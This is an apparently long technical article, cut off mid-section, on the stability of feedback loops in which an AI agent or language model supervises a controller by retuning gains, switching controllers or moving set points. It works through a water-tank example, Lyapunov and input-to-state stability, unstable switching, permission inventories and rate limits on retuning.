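# Stability and performance of feedback loops in which an AI agent tunes controllers, switches strategies and calls tools

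## Feedback, stability and the agent's place in the loop

Feedback control measures a process while it runs and uses the measurements to correct it. Thermostats, cruise control and autopilots all work this way. In most such equipment, an engineer chooses the correction rule before start-up and it then stays fixed. Adaptive control, which dates from the 1950s, lets part of the rule change during operation. Engineers are now giving that task to AI agents, which are learning systems or language models that retune a controller, swap it for another or act on the output of an external tool while the process is running. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, describe such an agent by its runtime authority, which can extend to the controller's parameters, the choice of controller, the workflow around it and even the goal. Whether the process stays under control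 while its controller keeps changing is a question of stability.

### A tank, a valve and a controller

A water tank supplies a factory. Water leaves at whatever rate the factory draws it, and a valve lets water in. In control terms, the tank is the plant, meaning the process being controlled. A plant's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future behaviour. The tank's state is a single number, the water level. The operator wants the level at a chosen set point, or reference, and the error x is the actual level minus the set point.

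The controller is the rule that turns x into a valve command. A proportional controller opens the valve beyond its usual position by an amount proportional to the shortfall, and the constant of proportionality is its gain. Suppose the tank has a cross-section of 2 square metres and the controller adds 1 cubic metre of inflow per minute for each metre of shortfall. Dividing inflow by cross-section gives the motion of the error:

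dx/dt = −kx, with k = 0.5 per minute.

The tank and controller now form a closed loop, because the level sets the valve position, which in turn affects the level. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a standard textbook, defines feedback by this mutual influence and warns that feedback can cause instability when engineers use it badly.

The proportional controller is the inner loop, the fast part that acts directly on the plant. Above it there can be a supervisor, a slower layer that sets the gain k, the set point or the type of controller but does not move the valve itself. The supervisor can be a shift engineer or a language model that reads the logs every few minutes. Such layering is ordinary practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes motor-current and joint controllers that react within microseconds to milliseconds and task planners that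 work over seconds or minutes, with each layer setting parameters for the one below. The layers need to run at different speeds because nested loops with similar speeds interact, and together they may destabilise the machine even if each worked when engineers tuned it separately.

### Stability, robustness and performance

A loop is exponentially stable if its error shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential from any starting point in the region of interest:

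|x(t)| ≤ M e^(−λt) |x(0)|, for some λ > 0 and M ≥ 1.

The constant M allows the error to grow before it decays. The tank's error is exactly x(0)e^(−kt), which decays from the start, so M = 1 and λ = k.

Few real loops have a solution that anyone can write down, and the standard way round this is a Lyapunov function, a positive measure V of the distance from the target. If V falls along every path the system can take, the system approaches the target, and nobody has to solve the equation. For the tank, take V = x². The chain rule gives

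dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = 2x · (−kx) = −2kx² = −2kV,

so V decays at rate 2k. This is the decay rate γ of the loop, here 1 per minute. An error of 40 cm falls to about 15 cm in two minutes, and V falls from 0.16 to about 0.022. In larger systems the work lies in finding a V that obeys dV/dt ≤ −γV and also stays between two fixed multiples of the squared error. Such a V certifies exponential stability only over the region in which both conditions hold.

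Stability in the model doesn't guarantee robustness, which is stability when the plant differs from the model, or good performance. *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from Lund's engineering faculty (LTH), defines performance as the response to commands and the suppression of load disturbances. Two gains for the tank show how far stability can diverge from robustness and performance. Both make the loop exponentially stable in the model.

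| Gain k | Decay rate of V | Lasting error if the factory draws an extra 0.1 m³ per minute | Measurement delay the loop tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per minute | 1 per minute | 10 cm | 3.1 minutes |
| 5 per minute | 10 per minute | 1 cm | 19 seconds |

The last column comes from a textbook result. If the level reading arrives τ minutes late, the equation becomes dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ), which is stable only while kτ is below π/2. An agent that monitored only the error would keep raising the gain k, and nothing in its logs would show a problem until a sensor slowed down and pushed kτ past that limit. Stability also doesn't guarantee safety, since a stable tank can still overflow on its way to the set point.

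### Disturbances and input-to-state stability

The extra draw from the factory is a disturbance, a push from outside the loop. With a disturbance d the tank obeys dx/dt = −kx + d, and its error satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−kt)|x(0)| + (1/k)·sup|d|,

where sup|d| is the largest size the disturbance reaches. The starting error fades, and what remains is proportional to the push. Input-to-state stability generalises this to nonlinear systems. It means that bounded disturbances produce only bounded deviations once the effect of the starting state has faded. As a formula,

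|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + g(sup|d|).

The function β grows with the starting error and dies away with time. The function g starts at zero and increases with the size of the disturbance. (Most textbooks write γ for g, a different quantity from the decay rate.)

Every stable linear system has this property, but stable nonlinear systems may not. Sontag (2021) gives the example dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*. When the input u is zero, this is the tank with k = 1, which is exponentially stable. When u is held at 1, the right-hand side becomes x² − x + 1, which never drops below 3/4, and x goes from zero to infinity in about 2.4 units of time. Even an input that decays to zero can make the state grow forever, as u = 1/√(2t + 2) does when x starts at √2. A common design method, cancelling a plant's nonlinearity with feedback, produces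 exactly this closed loop. Adding −x to the feedback law restores input-to-state stability. Both laws give stable loops when there are no disturbances, so testing without disturbances would not reveal the difference.

Lyapunov functions handle disturbances too. For the tank, dV/dt = −2kx² + 2xd, and since 2xd is never more than kx² + d²/k,

dV/dt ≤ −kV + d²/k.

Absorbing the disturbance uses half of the decay rate, leaving k of the original 2k. The same decay rate must also absorb any changes an agent makes to the controller.

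Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, apply input-to-state stability to the agent itself. They split a language model's chosen settings into an ideal value plus an error and treat the error as a disturbance. If the loop with ideal settings is input-to-state stable and the error is bounded, the state ends up in a band whose width scales with the size of the error and the time between calls to the model. They present this as a design template, not a theorem. In the tank example, a set point that is wrong by 5 cm leaves the level wrong by 5 cm, but the effect of a gain error grows as the level drifts, because the error multiplies x. A gain error large enough to make k negative drives the level away from the set point, however small the starting error. The template therefore suits references well, but it covers gains only if something else keeps them in a range where the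 loop is stable.

Combining a stable agent with a stable inner loop doesn't guarantee a stable system either. Sontag notes that input-to-state stable systems remain input-to-state stable when connected in series, where each system influences only the next. A supervisor that reads the tank level and then changes the controller creates a second feedback loop. The result extends to loops only under an extra condition, roughly that the feedback is weak enough for V to keep falling.

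### How good controllers can add up to an unstable loop

With one state and one gain, the tank is hard to destabilize. An agent can switch among gains arbitrarily often, provided they all stay above some positive minimum, because V = x² decreases under every one of them. Switching can cause instability once the loop has memory beyond this single state.

The usual cure for the tank's lasting 10 cm error gives it one. Integral action accumulates the error over time and adds a correction proportional to the total. Write z for the accumulated error and k_I for the integral gain:

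dz/dt = x, dx/dt = −kx − k_I·z.

Suppose a lightly damped tuning has k = 0.2 per minute, and the agent can choose between a mild integral gain of 1 and a strong one of 9 (per minute squared). Each gain gives a stable loop whose oscillations shrink like e^(−0.1t), so an error of 1 cm is below half a centimetre after eight minutes.

Suppose the agent switches to the strong gain each time the level passes the set point and back to the mild gain each time the accumulated error reaches zero. If the error starts at 1 cm and the accumulated error starts at zero, the error grows to about 6 cm after four minutes and 36 cm after eight.

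The quantity x² + k_I·z² acts as the energy of the loop and never rises while the gain is fixed. During the mild phase, the integrator accumulates past error in z. When the agent switches to the strong gain, x is zero and all the energy is in the k_I·z² term, so the switch multiplies it by nine. Damping removes only about a quarter of the energy during each mild phase and a tenth during each strong one. The switch back to the mild gain leaves the energy unchanged because z is then zero. The energy therefore grows about sixfold each cycle. Storing the product k_I·z instead of z, a common way to stop the valve jumping at a switch, still allows this growth, but at different switching moments.

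The agent's switching therefore destabilizes the loop even though each controller it chooses would stabilize the loop if left in place. The agent switches before the effects of the last change have died away, and the next controller may amplify what remains before reducing it. This is the early growth that the constant M permits. If the agent had waited long enough after each switch, damping would have outweighed this growth, which is the idea behind a minimum dwell time. Conversely, careful switching between two controllers that are each unstable on their own can produce a stable loop.

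An agent usually judges a candidate controller with a model built from recent data, and those data depend on the controller that was running when they were collected. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews adaptive schemes that unexpectedly became unstable and thinks some practitioners' distrust of such schemes is warranted. One explanation is that a model identified from a running plant is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A change that appears to improve performance when tested on the model may therefore make the real loop unstable if the new controller is outside that range. This can happen with any kind of agent, although a language model can propose much larger changes than a classical adaptive law.

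### Three roles for a language model

How much of this applies depends on the model's place in the loop. Du and Chan classify the literature by the language model's role and by which guarantee still holds.

In offline design, the model writes something that people or software check before it is used on the plant. For instance, LLM4PLC generates code for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory equipment, and then a verification step follows. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of help with controller design, along with research tasks such as writing simulation code and cleaning data. Once the controller is running, the model is out of the loop and classical analysis applies unchanged. If a language model proposed k = 0.5 for the tank last month, the stability analysis is the same as if a human engineer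 had proposed it.

At the other extreme, the model issues the control actions itself. RT-2, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, works this way, and Du and Chan find essentially no formal guarantee for it. Safety has to come from outside the model, for example from a monitor that vetoes any action that breaks a stated rule. A language model is also too slow for a loop that needs a correction every millisecond, but it can be fast enough for a process that changes slowly. Researchers have tried GPT-4o as the direct controller of the climate in a greenhouse with live plants, and a tank that takes minutes to respond would give a model similar time to act.

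Supervision lies between these arrangements. In LanguageMPC, a driving system, a language model adjusts the parameters of a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first step. In Du and Chan's formulation, the model returns settings θ at times t₁, t₂, …, at least one inference time apart. The inner loop holds each θ fixed until the next arrives, while still computing its action from the current state. If a call fails, the old settings stay in force.

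Du and Chan list inner-loop stability as the guarantee that supervision preserves. This holds between two calls if the settings in force are good, but it does not follow across calls. The tank with two integral gains diverges even though its inner loop is also stable between calls. In their survey of physical applications, Du and Chan acknowledge that stability across mode switches triggered by a language model remains largely unanalysed.

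## Writing down what the agent may change

Analysis of a supervised loop starts with a list of what the agent may change, how often, on what information, and how old that information is when a change takes effect. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published by CISA in the United States, ASD's ACSC in Australia and cybersecurity agencies from other countries, advises industrial operators to inventory every AI component and whatever relies on it. It also advises them to know in which states the AI gives unreliable results and to set thresholds for returning to conventional control.

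*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives such a list for a simulated chemical plant in which a language model supervises a reactor and a distillation column run by eight conventional controllers. The model may move each controller's set point within a stated range, change the feed rate, start a standby pump or request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling. It may not change the controllers' gains, write to a valve directly or interfere with the safety system. For the drum that collects the column's condensed vapour, the model can choose a set point between 16 and 40 kilomoles of liquid. The safety system stops the plant if the content falls to about 10.6 kilomoles or rises to about 45.4. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that even when a set point is within the permitted range, the plant may not move to it safely.

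Such a list determines which commands the software accepts. Predicting how the plant behaves when the agent uses them also requires a mathematical model of the agent. Eslami and Yu published one in March 2026, and Du and Chan published another in September. The two models treat the agent's decisions very differently.

### Agency as authority over the controller

Eslami and Yu begin with the information the agent has at time t:

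I(t) = {y(t), m(t), z(t), r(t)}.

Here y is the measurements, m the agent's memory, z the output of external tools and r the messages from people or other agents. From this information the agent can set up to four decision variables:

q(t) = {θ(t), σ(t), c(t), ζ(t)}.

The controller's parameters are θ, and σ is the index of the controller in force. The workflow c describes how estimators, planners and controllers connect, and ζ is the goal. The command to the plant is then

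u(t) = π_σ(I(t − τ_u); θ(t), ζ(t)),

where π_σ is the control law that σ selects and τ_u is the time it takes to compute a command. For the tank, y is the measured level, u the valve command, θ the gain k, σ the choice between the mild and the strong integral gain, and ζ the set point.

The decision variables have dynamics of their own. Parameters follow

dθ/dt = Φ(θ(t), I(t − τ_θ)),

so their rate of change depends on what the agent knew a time τ_θ earlier. The controller index and the workflow jump to new values that also depend on delayed information. Since that information includes measurements, the plant drives the decisions while the decisions drive the plant. Eslami and Yu therefore collect the plant state, the memory and all four decision variables into one larger state and study the stability of the whole.

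They define agency as the part of q that the system itself determines while it runs, and autonomy as the ability to generate commands without outside intervention under a fixed architecture. A proportional controller that has run the tank unattended for ten years is fully autonomous but has no agency. Yu and co-authors had already argued in *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (2025) that agency and autonomy vary independently.

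*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "autonomy" differently, to mean the extent to which an agent works without its user's involvement. An agent that asks the shift engineer to approve every new gain has little autonomy in this sense. In Eslami and Yu's model, the engineer's reply is one more input r, which adds delay, but the agent keeps its authority over k. An inventory is therefore safer if it records the permission itself as well as the level number.

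Eslami and Yu distinguish five levels of agency, each including the powers of those below it:

| Level | What the agent determines at run time | Resulting system | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed, or switched by a preset rule | k stays at 0.5 |
| 2 | Parameters, using memory | Time-varying | The agent raises k during the day shift |
| 3 | Choice among prepared controllers, goals or tools | Switched | The agent picks the mild or the strong integral gain |
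| 4 | Workflow | Hybrid | The agent inserts a demand forecaster between sensor and controller |
| 5 | Goals and new designs | Hybrid, with a design that itself evolves | The agent writes a new set point or control law |

In a time-varying system, the coefficients of the equations drift. A switched system jumps between a finite number of equations. A hybrid system can also jump in its state or structure. For example, inserting a new forecaster adds internal variables that need initial values.

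The levels rank an agent's powers by the mathematics they require, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Read literally, they put an agent that freely writes new set points at Level 5, because a set point is part of ζ, while an agent that chooses set points from a prepared list is only at Level 3. If the Level 5 agent writes one set point a day, the tank has hours to settle after each change, so stability is not at risk. But a Level 2 agent that can push k below zero can make the tank's level run away.

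### The language model as a slow supervisor

Du and Chan need fewer variables. Writing Λ for the language model, they express the calls and the held settings as

θ(t_k) = Λ(data, context), with t_(k+1) − t_k ≥ τ_LLM,

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(t_k)) for t_k ≤ t < t_(k+1).

The data are measurements and logs, and the context is instructions and earlier exchanges. The model takes time τ_LLM to answer, so settings that take effect at t_k are based on data from t_k − τ_LLM. The vector θ is broader than Eslami and Yu's θ and can contain gains, references, constraints, a mode number or the threshold that triggers the next call.

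Three properties separate Λ from an ordinary supervisory rule. The same prompt can produce different answers. Answers arrive as tokens, so the settings fall on a grid of values. And an answer can miss the ideal settings θ* by an error δ, whose size Du and Chan bound only in probability:

θ(t_k) = θ*(t_k) + δ(t_k), with P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε).

The function β limits how often the error exceeds any given size ε. If the control law changes by at most L_κ per unit change in its settings, an error δ in those settings changes the command by at most L_κ|δ|. The plant then receives a bounded extra input, which input-to-state stability is designed to handle.

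On the tank, L_κ is a fixed number for set points, but for gains it exists only if something else confines the level, because a gain error is multiplied by x. The probability bound applies to each call separately. If one answer in a thousand has an error above ε and the agent calls every five minutes, an error that large occurs about every three and a half days. Du and Chan concede that no general bound of this kind is available yet.

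In return, the model lets engineers apply existing theory about control over unreliable communication links. Du and Chan match the language model's defects to the problems of such links, treating inference time as a transmission delay, a failed call as a lost packet, and the grid of possible answers as a source of rounding error.

Du and Chan's Categories A, B and C are offline design, supervision and direct control, ordered by which guarantee still holds. The last column below follows from Eslami and Yu's definitions, though neither paper makes the comparison.

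| Category | What the language model does | Guarantee that survives | Main safeguard | Level of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, design-time | Writes a design before operation | Strong, by classical verification | Checks before use | 1 once the loop runs |
| B, supervisory | Changes settings during operation | Stability of the inner loop | Safety filter on each setting | 2 to 5 |
| C, dominant | Issues commands or plans itself | Weak, from experience only | External monitor that can veto | 1 to 5 |

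The two scales differ most in Category C. For example, a language model with frozen weights and no memory might read the level and set the valve. Its rule for turning measurements into commands never changes, so it has no agency and belongs at Level 1. But its guarantee is the weakest in the table, because nobody can write that rule down and analyse it. An inventory therefore has to record both which parts of the controller the agent may change and whether its output reaches an actuator directly.

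### Decisions inside the loop, mistakes from outside

Eslami and Yu model the agent's decisions as part of the dynamics, while Du and Chan treat its mistakes as an external disturbance. The difference matters when the agent's mistakes depend on the plant's state.

Suppose the tank runs under proportional control with k = 0.5 and no latency, and every five minutes the supervisor may shift the set point by s from the required level. Between calls the error obeys dx/dt = −k(x − s), so over five minutes the level covers about 92% of the distance to the shifted set point. The right shift is zero, since the inner loop would remove the error anyway. But suppose the supervisor shifts the set point 1.5 times as far as the error, in the opposite direction. When the level is 10 cm low, it moves the set point to 15 cm above the required level, and five minutes later the level is 13 cm high. It then moves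 the set point to 19 cm below the required level, which leaves the level 17 cm low. Every call multiplies the error by about −1.3.

In Eslami and Yu's model, the shift is a decision variable with the update rule s = −1.5x, and the factor of −1.3 follows in one line of algebra. In Du and Chan's model, the same shifts are errors δ of 15, 19 and 25 cm. No bound fixed in advance can cover these errors, because they grow with the deviation they cause.

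A software limit of ±5 cm on the shift restores the bound, and the level then ends up within 5 cm of its target, as input-to-state stability predicts. However, it never settles, and swings between 4.2 cm too high and 4.2 cm too low for as long as the supervisor keeps correcting. A 5 cm disturbance bound does not distinguish this permanent oscillation from a single harmless mistake.

Language models do make mistakes of this kind. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations, the drum sprang a leak, and an agent whose proposals went unchecked lowered the drum's level set point. The software accepted the command because it was within the permitted range, and the controller then drew off more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when no agent intervened.

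In further trials, two models kept issuing requests for more reflux, the flow of liquid from the drum back to the column, while the drum was draining, even after the researchers gave them the relevant information about the loops and liquid levels. These results can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the main campaign ran each case only once and the further trials used scenarios in which an agent had already failed. They do show that an agent's errors can add to the effect of a fault, and a bound estimated from normal operation would not account for such errors.

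Eslami and Yu's approach is therefore the better choice when someone knows the agent's update rule, or at least a firm bound on it, and the agent can change gains or controllers. Adaptive laws and threshold rules qualify. In Eslami and Yu's own simulations, the agent is a formula in which one parameter drifts towards 0.3·tanh(|x|) and the controller changes with the sign of one state variable. No one has such a formula for a language model, and they acknowledge that checking their assumptions for one may be difficult. They also represent an operator's message as its intended meaning plus an error Δ, but drop Δ from the analysis. The analysis therefore doesn't cover misunderstandings, such as when the operator writes "bring it down a bit" about the inflow and the agent lowers the level.

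A language model also returns new gains in steps, whereas the equation for dθ/dt describes smooth change. Software can smooth these steps by passing each new gain through a rate limiter, which bounds the rate of change whatever the model returns. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) does this for set points, which go through a limiter to a conventional layer, so the language model never commands the actuators directly. Without a limiter, each new gain is better treated as a switch of controller.

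The disturbance approach suits references and other settings that software can clip, especially when the agent's reasoning is unknown, because it needs no update rule. However, it assumes that the loop would be stable if every answer were ideal. If each choice between the tank's two integral gains counts as ideal, this assumption fails, because the loop is unstable even though δ is always zero.

An analyst can use both models in one loop. Gains and controller choices can be part of the dynamics, where limits on how fast the gains change and how often the controller switches enter Eslami and Yu's combined stability condition. The analyst can treat clipped set points as disturbances, provided that there is a separate check for oscillations like the one above.

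### An inventory for the tank

In the running example, suppose a language model supervises the tank, whose inner loop has a proportional gain k and an integral gain k_I. The model may adjust both gains, shift the set point and call a tool that forecasts the factory's demand.

Latency is the easiest entry to get wrong, because part of it comes from the age of the data. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), the language model receives the current gains and features of the last closed-loop response, such as overshoot, oscillation period and settling time, and returns new gains. Settling time can be measured only after the response has settled. Under proportional control with k = 0.5, the tank takes about eight minutes to come within 2% of a new set point, so a tuner that relies on settling time works with data at least that old, however fast the model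 is.

The other part is how long the agent takes to decide. Vyas and Mercangöz measured averages between 8 and 405 seconds per decision, depending on the language model and on how the software checked its proposals, but they paused the simulated plant during each decision. If nobody acts, a reflux pump failure in their plant forces a shutdown after about seven minutes, and the slowest configuration would use nearly all of that time. The inventory needs the worst-case decision time with the plant running, and software has to discard any answer that arrives after that time.

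| Variable | Permitted range | Update interval | Latency | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set point (ζ) | Required level ± 5 cm | At least 5 minutes | Up to 1 minute, or 3 with a forecast | Required level after two missed calls |
| Proportional gain k (θ) | 0.2 to 1 per minute, changing by at most 0.05 each minute | At least 15 minutes | Up to 11 minutes, including a ten-minute log | Last value |
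| Integral gain k_I (σ) | Mild (1) or strong (9 per minute squared) | At least 5 minutes | Up to 1 minute | Last choice, then mild after 30 minutes |
| Demand forecast (z) | Read only; software rejects negative values | On request | Up to 2 minutes | Last forecast for 10 minutes, then none |
| Valve command (u) | No access; the inner loop computes it | Every half second | Up to 1 second | Manual control |
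| Workflow (c), these limits, overflow cut-off | No access | None | None | Not needed |

These entries put the supervisor in Category B. It has authority over parameters, controller choice and goal but not over workflow. Eslami and Yu's cumulative levels don't describe this combination exactly.

The fallback for k_I is to keep the last choice, because changing it would itself switch the controller. If k_I reverted to mild after every failed call and returned to strong after every successful one, how often the controller changed would depend on the network connection. Similarly, in most of Vyas and Mercangöz's configurations, the software sends no new command after four rejected proposals, so the plant's settings stay the same and the conventional controllers keep running.

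The inner loop has to stay stable for every combination of values within the permitted ranges. The table below gives the delay in the level reading at which the loop becomes unstable, calculated in much the same way as the limit kτ < π/2 for the proportional controller.

| | Mild integral gain | Strong integral gain |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2 per minute | 12 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| k = 1 per minute | 43 seconds | 6.4 seconds |

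Under proportional control alone, a lower k made the loop more tolerant of delay. With integral action, the loop tolerates the least delay at the lowest permitted k, because k now supplies the damping. The inventory allows k = 0.2 together with the strong integral gain, and that combination is stable only because the valve loop's latency stays within one second. If maintenance staff fitted a sensor that took two seconds to report, the loop would become unstable at those settings without any change to the agent's permissions.

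The update intervals also need a calculation. The switching pattern that made the tank diverge changed controller about once a minute on average, so a five-minute minimum rules it out but still allows other patterns. For the proportional gain, the rate limit turns each change the agent requests into a ramp, so moving from 0.2 to 1 takes at least 16 minutes. Whether that is slow enough depends on how much a changing gain reduces the loop's decay rate.

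## Setting limits on how fast the agent retunes a controller

The tank's inventory lets the supervisor set the proportional gain k anywhere between 0.2 and 1 per minute, and the loop is stable at every fixed value in that range. However, a loop with two or more states may diverge while its parameters keep changing, even if it would settle whenever they stopped. For such a loop, stability at every fixed gain does not mean the agent can change the gain as it likes.

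### Stable at every setting, unstable in motion

The classic counterexample is a two-state system due to the mathematicians Markus and Yamabe:

dx₁/dt = (−1 + 1.5 cos² t)·x₁ + (1 − 1.5 sin t cos t)·x₂

dx₂/dt = (−1 − 1.5 sin t cos t)·x₁ + (−1 + 1.5 sin² t)·x₂

To check a single setting, freeze the four coefficients at their values at some instant. A system with constant coefficients is stable when its eigenvalues all have negative real parts, because those real parts are the rates at which its solutions grow or decay. Here the diagonal coefficients always add up to −0.5 and the determinant is always 0.5, so the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.66i at every instant. Every frozen system decays like e^(−t/4). Yet the moving system has the solution

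x₁ = e^(t/2) cos t, x₂ = −e^(t/2) sin t,

which grows about 150-fold in ten units of time.

At each instant, the state grows at rate 1/2 in one direction and shrinks at rate 1 in the direction at right angles to it. The equations also rotate the state by one radian per unit of time. When the coefficients are fixed, this rotation carries the state out of the growing direction, and the state shrinks on average. When the coefficients vary, the growing direction turns at the same speed as the state, so the state never leaves it. *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) traces the failure to an extra term that appears in the equations when the eigenvectors move and does not show up in the eigenvalues. An agent that retunes in response to the plant's oscillations can produce this synchronised motion without anyone intending it.

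There are simpler counterexamples. *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013) gives dx₁/dt = −x₁ + e^(2t)·x₂ with dx₂/dt = −x₂, where both eigenvalues stay at −1 while x₁ grows like e^t. But there one coefficient itself grows without limit, which no sensible controller would allow. In Markus and Yamabe's system no coefficient ever exceeds 1.75 in size. (The Markus–Yamabe conjecture, which *Some open problems in low dimensional dynamical systems* (2020) dates to 1960, is a separate matter and concerns nonlinear systems whose equations do not change with time.)

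Whether the loop is stable depends on how fast its coefficients turn. Suppose they turn at ω radians per unit of time instead of 1. In coordinates that turn with them, the system has constant coefficients with determinant (1 − ω)² − 0.5, and it is stable exactly when the determinant is positive. The loop therefore settles if ω is below 0.29 and diverges if ω is between 0.29 and 1.71. It also settles if ω is above 1.71, because the growing direction then turns too fast for the state to follow. Few plants allow such an exact calculation, so engineers usually rely on a condition that guarantees stability when the parameters change slowly enough.

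### The slow-variation condition

*A note on uniform exponential stability of linear periodic time-varying systems* (2019) credits early work on slowly varying systems to Desoer, Coppel and Rosenbrock. The argument needs a Lyapunov function V(x, θ) that may depend on the controller's parameters θ as well as on the state x. It rests on two assumptions:

- With θ frozen at any permitted value, V decays at rate γ or faster.
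- When θ moves no faster than ρ, its motion alone changes V at a rate of at most LρV.

The constant L measures how strongly V depends on the parameters, relative to its own size. By the chain rule,

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x)·(dx/dt) + (∂V/∂θ)·(dθ/dt) ≤ −γV + LρV = −(γ − Lρ)V.

If γ > Lρ, then V still decays exponentially, at the reduced rate γ − Lρ. Eslami and Yu use this inequality as the adaptation part of their stability theorem. If γ falls below Lρ, the loop may still be stable, but this V is not enough to prove it.

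The tank with integral action shows the calculation in full. Its equations are dz/dt = x and dx/dt = −kx − k_I·z. Take

V = x² + k·x·z + k_I·z².

With both gains fixed, dV/dt = −kV exactly, so the decay rate γ equals k, which is at least 0.2 per minute over the permitted range. When k changes, V changes by x·z per unit change in k. Since x² + k_I·z² is at least 2√k_I·|xz|, |xz| is at most V/(2√k_I − k). With the mild integral gain of 1 and k no larger than 1, this makes L at most 1. The supervisor may therefore change k by less than 0.2 per minute. The inventory's limit of 0.05 uses a quarter of the guaranteed decay rate, and less with the strong integral gain.

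Another choice of V is the energy x² + k_I·z², which does not contain k and never rises while k is positive. Even sudden changes in k therefore cannot make the tank diverge, as long as k stays positive, k_I stays fixed and the measurements are current. Some families of controllers have this property by design and don't need the rate limit.

### Where L comes from

For a linear loop dx/dt = A(θ)x, the usual choice is a quadratic function V = xᵀP(θ)x, where the matrix P solves

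A(θ)ᵀP + PA(θ) = −I.

With θ frozen, dV/dt is then −|x|², and γ is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of P. *The impact of high frequency-based stability on the onset of action potentials* (2024) uses a function of this form, with P changing slowly in time, to study models of neurons. To find L, an analyst differentiates P with respect to θ and takes the largest value of |xᵀ(∂P/∂θ)x| / xᵀPx over all states and permitted settings. This is a standard eigenvalue computation at each setting. A quicker bound is

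L ≤ 2·‖P‖·‖∂A/∂θ‖,

where the double bars denote the size of a matrix. As a setting approaches the edge of stability, P grows. That lowers γ and raises this bound on L, so the permitted speed falls roughly with the square of ‖P‖.

Markus and Yamabe's system shows how much the choice of method matters, because the exact limit on how fast its parameter can change is known. The parameter is the angle of the coefficients, and ρ is the speed at which that angle turns.

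| Method | γ | L | Highest speed it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| P from the equation above, quick bound on L | 0.136 | 22 | 0.006 |
| Same P, exact L | 0.136 | 2.12 | 0.064 |
| P matched to the frozen oscillation | 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| Exact calculation | | | 0.29 |

All three guarantees are correct, but the weakest would limit the agent to retuning at about a fiftieth of the speed the loop tolerates. The table also shows why γ and L have to come from the same V. Combining γ from the third row with L from a different function would not give a valid guarantee.

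The matrix A(θ) describes the plant and controller together, so the calculation needs a plant model that is accurate at every setting the agent may choose, including settings nobody has tried. On a real plant, getting such a model is harder than doing the arithmetic. Nonlinear plants have no general equation to solve for V, but Mazenc and Malisoff, in *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions for Slowly Time-Varying Systems*, construct suitable functions for some classes, including systems with disturbances. The parameters may also change without a direct request from the agent. Many aircraft controllers, for example, use gain scheduling, which means they look up their gains in a table indexed by flight condition. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, prove that an adaptive controller built on such a table keeps all signals bounded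 if the commands it has to track vary slowly enough. A supervisor that may only move set points can still change the gains too fast in such a loop, because moving the set points changes the flight condition.

If a language model's numerical gains pass through a rate limiter, the limiter sets ρ. L depends only on V and the range of settings, so using a language model does not make L harder to find.

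### Smoothing a language model's steps

Because a language model changes gains in steps, the condition applies only to the parameter that reaches the controller after smoothing.

Suppose a loop has γ = 0.6 per second and L = 0.8. Then ρ must stay below 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 per second. The model asks for a change of 1.5 in the parameter, and software passes the request through a first-order filter:

dθ/dt = (θ_request − θ)/T.

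The parameter moves fastest at the start, at a speed of 1.5/T, so the time constant T must be above 2 seconds. With T = 3 seconds, the initial speed is 0.5 and the guaranteed decay rate drops to 0.2 per second, then rises back towards 0.6 as the parameter settles. The change is 95% complete after nine seconds.

This figure assumes that the gap between the requested and actual parameter values never exceeds 1.5. If the model increases the requested value again before the parameter has caught up, the gap widens and the parameter moves faster than planned. Calculating T from the full width of the permitted range is safer. A rate limiter avoids the problem because it caps the parameter's speed regardless of the gap.

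A single step through a filter that is too fast does little harm. With T = 1 second, the speed exceeds 0.75 for only 0.7 seconds, during which V can grow by at most about 20%. A long run of such steps can do more harm if each arrives before the loop has recovered from the last. If software applies the step of 1.5 with no smoothing, V can jump by a factor of up to e^(0.8 × 1.5), or about 3.3, and the analyst has to treat the step as a controller switch with that jump factor.

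The inventory treats the change in the tank's integral gain, k_I, from mild to strong as a switch, but software could ramp it instead. With k at 0.2 and the same V as before, k_I can rise by only about 0.2 per minute at the mild end, so a ramp at constant speed would take about 40 minutes. A ramp that speeds up in proportion to k_I could finish in just over 11 minutes. The gain can be lowered at any speed, because lowering it can only reduce V.

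Eslami and Yu recommend filtering or rate-limiting parameter updates. The condition that sets the size of the limit is supported by its proof, but their simulation is weak evidence for it. The simulation uses γ = 0.609, L = 0.8 and the update law dθ/dt = ρ(θ* − θ), in which ρ is the gain of a filter rather than the speed of θ. Since the target θ* stays below 0.3, a filter gain of 3.5 moves θ at no more than about 1 per second if θ starts in the same range. The plant equation they give also doesn't contain θ, so changes in θ could not have caused the divergence they show.

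### Drift in a quiet loop

The condition assumes that every permitted setting is stable. The best-known problems in adaptive control arose when that assumption was false or when the plant had dynamics that the proofs left out.

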